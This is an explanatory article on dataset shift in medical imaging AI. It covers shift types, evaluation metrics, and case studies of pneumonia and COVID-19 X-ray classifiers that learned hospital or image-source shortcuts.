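# Dataset shift failures in deployed medical imaging and other applied machine learning

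## What dataset shift is and how medical AI is tested

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. More exactly, it is a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which covers how often each kind of input occurs, how often each label occurs, and how the two are related. In medical imaging, the input is an image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph, and the label is usually a diagnosis. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how their doctors record diagnoses, and these change over time. A model that is accurate at one hospital may therefore be inaccurate at another.

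Epidemiologists had worked on a version of dataset shift by 1966 and econometricians by 1977 (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*). The early methods suited data with few variables, but a deep neural network takes in every pixel of an image, and nobody can list in advance which features it will come to rely on.

### Training and the held-out test

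A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a guess at its label y, usually in the form of a score or a probability. To train one, developers collect examples whose labels they know and choose a loss function L, which grows as the guess moves away from the true label. They then adjust f until the average loss over their n examples is small:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Developers want to minimize the expected loss over every patient the model will be used on. Nobody can calculate that, so they minimize the average loss over the collected examples instead. This substitution is sound only if future patients come from the same population as the examples. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) identify this as the crucial assumption of the approach in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*.

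A flexible model can also fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on any others (overfitting), so its error on the training examples is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore usually split their data into three sets, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes. They train the model on a training set, monitor its progress on a validation set, and measure its performance at the end on a test set they have held back. If they keep revising the model and checking it against the same test set, information from that set leaks into the model and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

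Randomly splitting one collection of images gives the training and test sets the same distribution, so the test can detect overfitting but not dataset shift. After a hospital installs the model, new images arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so accuracy can fall for some time before anyone can measure it.

### How a distribution can change

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of images and diagnoses. Probability theory gives two ways to factor it:

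P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of images, P(y) the share of patients with each diagnosis, P(y | x) the probability of a diagnosis given the image, and P(x | y) the distribution of images among patients with a given diagnosis. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose researchers exclude noisy CT scans from a training set, but the hospital using the model keeps them. The hospital's images differ overall, but any given image still implies the same thing about the tumour in it, so the relation the model learned remains valid in principle. Whether the model works in practice depends on whether it learned that relation across the full range of images. Dockès and colleagues studied this with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study,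 by training models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked and testing them on 9,000 others. Models did worse on older people when they had been trained on younger ones, though a flexible model beat a simple linear one with or without the shift. Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a model will work on kinds of image missing from its training data.

In **prevalence shift** (or label shift), P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. This is a natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes: more people may fall ill this month, but the illness looks as it did before. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector whose developers train it in August on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has not changed its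 appearance, and yet the August probabilities are now wrong, as Bayes' rule makes plain:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

When P(y) rises, the probability of pneumonia given any particular film also rises. If the share of patients with pneumonia goes from 0.1% to 5%, the odds for every film rise by a factor of about 53, so an X-ray with a 1% probability of pneumonia in August would have a probability of about 35% in January. A hospital that knows its new prevalence can correct the model by adjusting the odds this way, without retraining. Hospitals often don't know it, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) notes that an accurate estimate is hard to get in clinical practice.

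In **concept shift**, the relation between image and label itself changes, for example because two hospitals define a diagnosis differently. Castro and colleagues give the case of an international project in which some centres use a slightly different grading scale, or in which trainees label the images at one centre and senior radiologists at another. The same picture then gets a different label depending on where it is, and a model that has faithfully learned the old scale is wrong by the new one. They see no clear remedy short of calibrating the labels or doing part of the labelling again. (Prevalence shift also alters P(y | x), as the pneumonia example showed, but only as a consequence of the change in P(y). In concept shift the meaning of the label has moved.)

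These types of shift rarely occur alone in real hospitals. Castro and colleagues describe a brain tumour model trained on high-resolution research scans, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and younger patients. The clinical images differ in quality, the brains differ in size and appearance, and some types of tumour are more common than in the training data. Wan and colleagues drop the requirement that P(y | x) stay the same under covariate shift, arguing that unmeasured differences between patients will usually change it.

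The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that the simple correction for prevalence can badly distort a model's probabilities when the real cause is a change in the images. The two are easy to confuse because a new scanner can alter the distribution of a model's outputs much as a rise in disease would. A new scanner can also leave the outputs looking normal. When the researchers changed the mix of scanners in batches of 250 mammography exams, a statistical test on the model's outputs detected the change only 25% of the time. Nearly all the tests that compared image features detected it at least 80% of the time.

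### What the scores measure

Most medical classifiers return a number for each patient, and the hospital flags everyone above some threshold. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is what a doctor looking at an alert most wants to know.

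Prevalence shift alone does not change sensitivity or specificity. If P(x | y) is fixed, sick patients get the same spread of scores as before, and so do healthy ones. Positive predictive value does change, because it depends on prevalence. Among 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic where 30% have the condition, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce 270 true positives and 70 false positives, a positive predictive value of 79%. Among 1,000 patients in a screening programme where 1% have it, the same model would produce 9 true positives and 99 false positives, a positive predictive value of 8%.

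| | Clinic (30% prevalence) | Screening (1% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 9 |
| Patients without the condition | 700 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 270 / 340 = 79% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

In general, with prevalence π,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

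Both columns describe the same model, which distinguishes sick people from healthy people equally well in each setting. About four in five of its alerts are correct in the clinic, compared with about one in twelve in the screening programme.

Wan and colleagues cite a model for deep vein thrombosis as an example of prevalence shift. The model had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care than in the hospital setting where its developers built it. By the arithmetic above, a change in prevalence alone could not have lowered either number. The primary care patients must also have differed in some other way, perhaps by having milder disease that was harder to spot.

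Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, so researchers summarize performance across all thresholds in a single number, the **AUC**, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Most results on medical models are AUCs.

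AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. If all of its probabilities were divided by 100, a woman almost certain to have cancer would appear to be at very low risk, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

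AUC does not measure **calibration**, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the condition. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart disease risk that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. Their AUCs were practically the same, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the customary 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the model with the slightly higher AUC, which overestimated risk, would select 206 and lead to overtreatment.

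A lower AUC at a new hospital is ambiguous because, as the paper *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains, AUC depends on both the mix of patients and whether the model is valid for them. If patients at the new hospital are more alike, they are harder for any model to rank, so AUC can drop even if the model is still valid.

### Shortcuts and external tests

A **shortcut** is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, and they argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains as a medical example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by inserting a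 drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model can score well by detecting drains, but this doesn't help it diagnose untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

Shortcuts can also let a network predict things that an image doesn't directly show. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language of AI in medicine, describes how Hill and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, presumably because it picked up something in the images that correlated with diet.

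In the terms of the previous formulas, a shortcut links the label to some mark m in the image, and the model comes to rely on P(y | m). That probability can change from one hospital to the next even if the disease looks identical in both. An **internal test**, meaning evaluation on held-out data from the same sources as the training data, contains the same link between mark and label, so the model gets full credit for exploiting it. An **external test** uses data from a site or source that supplied no training data, and there the link may be weaker, or absent, or reversed. (Clinical researchers often count patients from a later period at the same hospital as external too, under the name of temporal validation.)

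An external test can miss a model's failures if its data underrepresent the same patients as the training data. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every dataset, including those that other teams collected independently. They also cite a 2017 competition with a million-dollar prize for predicting lung cancer from CT scans. The people scanned had to be smokers and could not have had recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could pass a test at a second hospital with the same entry rules and still misclassify signs of another lung disease as cancer in routine care.

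### Kinds of evidence

When someone reports that a medical model has failed, it matters a great deal what sort of event they are reporting.

Most of the literature consists of **retrospective experiments**, in which researchers run a model on stored images that have already been diagnosed. A typical result comes from a 2019 international challenge on skin images. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its sensitivity averaged over the diagnoses) was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging. These experiments are the best way to find out why a model fails, because researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the hospital or which part of the image is masked. But no patient's care depends on the outcome, and often nobody meant to sell the model.

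**Tests of marketed products** run software that a company already sells on cases the company did not choose. A poor result therefore applies to a product that hospitals can buy. But these tests usually use stored cases and evaluate one version of the product at one threshold, and the company may have changed both since.

**Failures seen in live use** happen while staff are relying on the model for real patients. For example, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert went out of service during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients. Everyday problems such as blurred photographs and ignored alerts appear only in live use, and only then can a bad prediction hurt someone. The cause of a failure is also hardest to identify in live use, because confirmed diagnoses may be missing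 or late, several things usually change at once, and a doctor who acts on an alert may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right.

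## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital would also work on X-rays from another. To their knowledge, nobody had checked this for a deep learning model in radiology. Accuracy often fell at the new hospital. The researchers also found that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and that this helped it predict who had pneumonia.

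### The data and the network

The study was a retrospective experiment on 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American institutions.

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai Hospital | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

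Pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the others. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

The researchers used DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network with about seven million parameters. They took a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on X-rays shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. This reproduced the design of CheXNet, a 2017 pneumonia detector whose developers claimed it matched radiologists on the NIH images.

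They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. At these two hospitals they set aside 20% of patients for testing, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals for Indiana:

| Trained on | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
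|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. Internal testing alone would not have revealed this drop. With a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the network wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at the two training hospitals and 77% at Indiana.

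The joint network had an AUC of 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital alone. When the researchers combined the same two groups of patients, its AUC rose to 0.931.

### Why the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861

AUC compares random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in a pooled test set the two often come from different hospitals.

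Consider a rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. Applying the overall prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% gives approximately these numbers:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,134 | 27,316 |

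A random image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai with probability 2,869 / 3,134, or 91.5%. A random image without pneumonia comes from NIH with probability 21,797 / 27,316, or 79.8%. There are then three possibilities for a random pair:

- The image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.798 = 73% of pairs, and the rule ranks all of them correctly.
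- Both images are from the same hospital. This happens in about 25% of pairs. The scores are tied, and AUC counts a tie as half correct.
- The image with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. This happens in about 2% of pairs, and the rule ranks all of them wrongly.

AUC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 from the actual test set. A rule that used no medical information therefore scored higher on that test set than any network in the study did on a single hospital's patients.

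The same reasoning explains the joint network's overall AUC of 0.931. Its AUCs within each hospital determine how well it ranked the 25% of pairs from the same hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least about 98% of the pairs in the first group correctly, a far higher share than for pairs from the same hospital.

This behaviour is statistically correct for the pooled patients. Based on the hospital alone, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH one. A network that can identify the hospital lowers its training loss by adjusting its predictions to each hospital's prevalence. The adjustment does not help at Indiana, because all the patients there come from one site that was not in the training data.

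The joint network had the highest AUC of the three on the Indiana images, although the intervals overlap heavily because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. These results therefore don't show that pooling made the network worse for Indiana. Much of the gap between its internal AUC of 0.931 and its Indiana AUC of 0.815 comes from an inflated internal score.

### How a network identifies a hospital

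This explanation holds only if a network can identify the hospital from the image. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). It also correctly classified 737 of 771 images (95.6%) from Indiana, which had far fewer training images.

One clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. Hospitals use different markers, and the network's heatmaps were often brightest over them. Cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that the network may have relied on subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress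 their images.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 (the NIH images) and PadChest. A network could distinguish the first two collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only the 8 × 8 pixels at the centre of the image. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded which hospital an image came from, even when that hospital had supplied no training data.

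A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the department could also help a network guess the diagnosis. The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

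### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The results so far show that a network could have used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but they don't prove that it did, because NIH and Mount Sinai also differ in patients' age, disease severity and much else. To isolate the effect of the difference in prevalence between the hospitals, the researchers assembled five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each had an overall prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women.

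The second column below gives the AUC of ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated in the same way as before.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

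When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, identifying the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the difference in prevalence grew, the AUC at the training hospitals rose and pulled ahead of the AUC at Indiana.

This is the strongest causal evidence in the study because the researchers set the supposed cause themselves and kept the hospitals, labelling methods, network design and total number of pneumonia cases the same in every cohort. The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the gain can't simply be due to Mount Sinai's cases being easier to spot.

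The evidence that these networks became worse at Indiana is weaker. The AUC there fell from 0.732 in the balanced cohort to 0.641 in the most extreme one, but the confidence intervals (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730) overlap. The researchers tested whether each network's internal score differed from its Indiana score, but not whether the Indiana scores differed from one another.

Compton and colleagues tested equalizing disease prevalence across hospitals as a remedy. They divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and measured the lowest accuracy among the groups, called worst-group accuracy. Adding a second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included patients from that hospital. Discarding healthy patients until the two hospitals' prevalences matched raised it in 45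 of those 47 settings, but a network trained on the balanced data beat one trained on the original hospital alone in only 33 of the 45.

### Differences in labelling

The lower scores elsewhere could also be due to differences in how the three institutions labelled their images. Curators at Indiana read the written reports, while NIH used software with handcrafted rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained their own text classifier on 405 reports, and it counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% prevalence may therefore reflect a looser definition of pneumonia, which would be concept shift.

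Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels are the main problem in general. They trained networks on large public collections and tested each network on the other collections. Detectors for an enlarged heart or for fluid around the lungs transferred well, which would be surprising if a change in the images were the main obstacle. Pneumonia detectors transferred badly, particularly to and from the NIH collection. When other teams relabelled some of the NIH images, their labels agreed poorly with the originals, and agreement was worst for pneumonia.

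Differences in labelling could account for part of the drop between NIH and Mount Sinai, but they can't explain why the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.899 across the artificial cohorts, where the labelling methods stayed fixed. In the balanced cohort, the network also did about as well at Indiana as it did internally, even though Indiana used a different labelling method.

Later results also suggest that differences in labelling do not fully explain poor transfer between datasets. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on MIMIC-CXR, where their average AUC over six findings was between 0.76 and 0.89. On CheXpert it was between 0.50 and 0.58, although the same software had produced the labels for both collections. Scores this close to chance are hard to reconcile with the good transfer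 Cohen and colleagues saw for some of the same findings. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed for all their training runs, so their set-up may explain part of the drop.

The 2018 study's full results were more mixed than its best-known numbers. The researchers made five comparisons between internal and external performance and found a significant drop in three. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did slightly worse at Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the differences could have been due to chance. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, said in a statement quoted by Radiology Business that such models "can generalize well, but this cannot be taken for granted". No hospital was using any of these networks.

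### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Metal markers vary between hospitals, so an external test can reveal that a model depends on them. Reliance on chest drains, the pneumothorax shortcut described earlier, is harder to detect this way because most hospitals use them. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use to doctors.

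In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how chest drains affected the performance of a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain. He then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and labelled 80% of them as showing a drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

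The average thus hid the network's weakness on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, tested on other X-rays, also did poorly on pneumothorax without drains and improved as the share of cases with drains rose.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain the drain shortcut in the same way as the hospital shortcut. Pneumothorax is more common among patients with drains, so ordinary training adjusts the network's predictions to each group's prevalence. To test this, they built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. A DenseNet-121 trained on this set had an AUC of 0.995 when the pneumothorax patients had drains and the others didn't. When the pneumothorax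 patients had no drains and the others did, the AUC was 0.226, which means the network usually gave the higher score to the patient without a pneumothorax.

Yet the network had also learned what a pneumothorax looks like. When the researchers recalibrated its scores so that both groups had the same assumed prevalence, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons. The correction requires a person or another model to record whether each patient has a drain. The test set contained only 100 images.

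Larger pretrained networks were also affected, but less. MedImageInsight, a general-purpose model for medical images, had AUCs of 0.898 and 0.642 in the two comparisons when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of it. An earlier system from IBM Watson Health first located the lungs, then examined the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax. Its developers, Graf, Sitek and colleagues, report comparable performance with and without drains in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020).

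### A system connected to a hospital in Vietnam

All of these experiments used stored images. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) followed VinDr-CXR, a system they had connected to the live image archive of Phu Tho General Hospital in northern Vietnam. The system's main task was to separate abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones. The developers had trained the classifier for this task on 38,065 X-rays from other sources and did not alter it during the trial, which covered November and December 2020.

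They summarized its performance with the **F1 score**, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number (their harmonic mean). If TP is the number of true positives, FP of false positives and FN of false negatives, then

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN) / 2)

A perfect classifier scores 1. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so the score does not count normal X-rays that the model correctly identifies.

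The system's F1 score was 0.831 on the developers' validation set of 9,611 images, but 0.653 (95% confidence interval 0.635–0.671) at Phu Tho, based on 6,285 examinations matched to a radiologist's report. The system flagged 68.6% of the abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the normal ones.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them:

- Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the examinations at Phu Tho.
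- The training images came from two types of X-ray equipment, and Phu Tho used only one of them.
- Many of the missed cases were broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images.
- The hospital's radiologists had clinical information about their patients that the system did not have.

F1, like positive predictive value, depends on prevalence. If 48.4% of the Phu Tho X-rays had been abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 of about 0.74. Assuming that the validation set had a similar prevalence to the training set, the change in prevalence explains roughly half of the fall in F1 from 0.831 to 0.653. The other half reflects a reduced ability to tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones, or a change in what counted as abnormal. Such a change is plausible because radiologists had labelled the development images directly, while at Phu Tho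 a program counted a report as normal only if it contained stock phrases for four parts of the chest.

The developers, several of whom worked for the company behind the system, still thought the result justified reasonable confidence in using it. They compared it with the average F1 of 0.387 for four radiologists in the CheXNet study. But those radiologists were looking only for pneumonia, and in different images, so the comparison is of little help in judging the result at Phu Tho.

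The trial also did not affect patients' care, so the hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for consent. It measured the system's accuracy on incoming patients but could not show what would happen if doctors relied on the system.

The system's developers propose improving it by fine-tuning it on data from the hospital where it will be used. Cohen and colleagues had argued against this two years earlier, because a network may only be adapting to how local doctors label images. In that case, fine-tuning would raise the score at that hospital without making the network better at recognizing disease.

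## COVID-19 X-ray detectors that learned the source of the image

In 2020, researchers described hundreds of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, and many reported accuracies above 90%. Many had trained their models on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another. Recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia networks in the previous section because pneumonia was more common at one hospital than at the other. In the COVID-19 datasets, a model could classify nearly every image correctly just by recognising its source.

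### How researchers assembled the datasets

When the pandemic began, there was no archive of COVID-19 X-rays. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020) describes one that Cohen and colleagues started on the code-sharing site GitHub, taking many of the images from figures in scientific publications. The archive was small at first, and according to *Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Imaging Data Acquisition, Segmentation and Diagnosis* (April 2020), most X-ray studies relied on two online datasets with only 70 images from COVID-19 patients.

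Images of people without COVID-19 were plentiful, and researchers took them from older collections such as the NIH's. Another popular choice was a set of 5,863 pneumonia and normal X-rays, all from children, on the competition website Kaggle.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) lists several early results on such mixtures. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle and reported 98% accuracy. Another network, COVID-Net, had a reported accuracy of 92% on a test set with 100 images of healthy lungs, 100 of other pneumonia and 31 of COVID-19. A network that missed every COVID-19 case and got everything else right would have scored 87% on that test.

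### Why the source nearly determines the label

Consider again a rule that ignores the content of an X-ray and ranks patients by source alone. Let a be the share of COVID-19 images that come from the first source, and b the share of the other images that come from the second. If the rule scores everything from the first source higher, then

AUC = (a + b) / 2

In the pooled pneumonia test, 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 79.8% of the other images came from NIH. A model that identified only the hospital would have an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, which is the 0.86 calculated earlier. If every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every other image from a second source, both shares are 100% and the AUC is 1.

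This kind of confounding is also harder to correct than unequal prevalence. Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, so researchers could measure a network's AUC within one hospital or discard healthy patients until the prevalences matched. Neither is possible when one source has only sick patients and the other has only healthy ones. No training image shows a COVID-19 patient scanned on the equipment used for the healthy patients, and a network can rely entirely on the source without increasing its training loss.

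### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn without seeing the disease. They combined the 144 images then in the GitHub collection with X-rays from NIH, CheXpert and the Kaggle children's set. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to identify the collection each image came from.

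The AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection apart from NIH was 0.928, from CheXpert 0.987, and from the children's X-rays 0.993. These AUCs are higher than networks usually reach when detecting pneumonia with the lungs in full view.

The network recognised the three older collections much better than the COVID-19 collection from GitHub, where it correctly identified the source of only 88 of 144 images. Doctors around the world had uploaded these images, and Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the collection therefore had no consistent look. A network trained on it might learn to recognise the sources of the COVID-negative images and label everything else COVID-19.

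Their second experiment supports this. They trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the older collections, then tested it with negatives from the third. The lungs were still hidden, so an unbiased test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out NIH, 0.62 for CheXpert and 0.36 for the children's X-rays. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. The AUC for the children's X-rays was below chance because those images looked even less like the training negatives than the COVID-19 images did.

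Covering the lungs with a black square shows how much information about the source lies outside them, but it can't show whether a network that sees the whole image uses that information.

### Testing the detectors at other hospitals

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on whole images. They used DenseNet-121, the network from the pneumonia studies, and followed the training methods described in recent COVID-19 papers. They trained one set of networks on each of two datasets and tested each set on both.

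| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 source | GitHub collection, 408 images | BIMCV-COVID-19+, 1,596 images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain |
| Negative source | NIH, 112,120 images | PadChest, 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia |
| AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Dataset I followed the common practice of 2020. Ranking its images by source alone would give an AUC above 0.999, even though about a quarter of its GitHub images were negative for COVID-19. The networks trained on it lost about half of their margin over chance when tested on Dataset II.

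The researchers had expected Dataset II to produce fewer shortcuts because both of its collections came from the same region and research team. Instead, the networks trained on it had an even larger drop in AUC. The two collections still came from different periods and partly from different hospitals, and every positive image was in one and every negative image in the other.

Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Concept shift was a more serious possibility. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, but the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained, however, when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

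To see what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images.

The researchers then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also often added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

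Editing the images gave the clearest evidence of what caused the network's predictions. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. After the marker swap, the probability for the positive image fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network must also have been using something else. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted probability, but only to about 0.8%.

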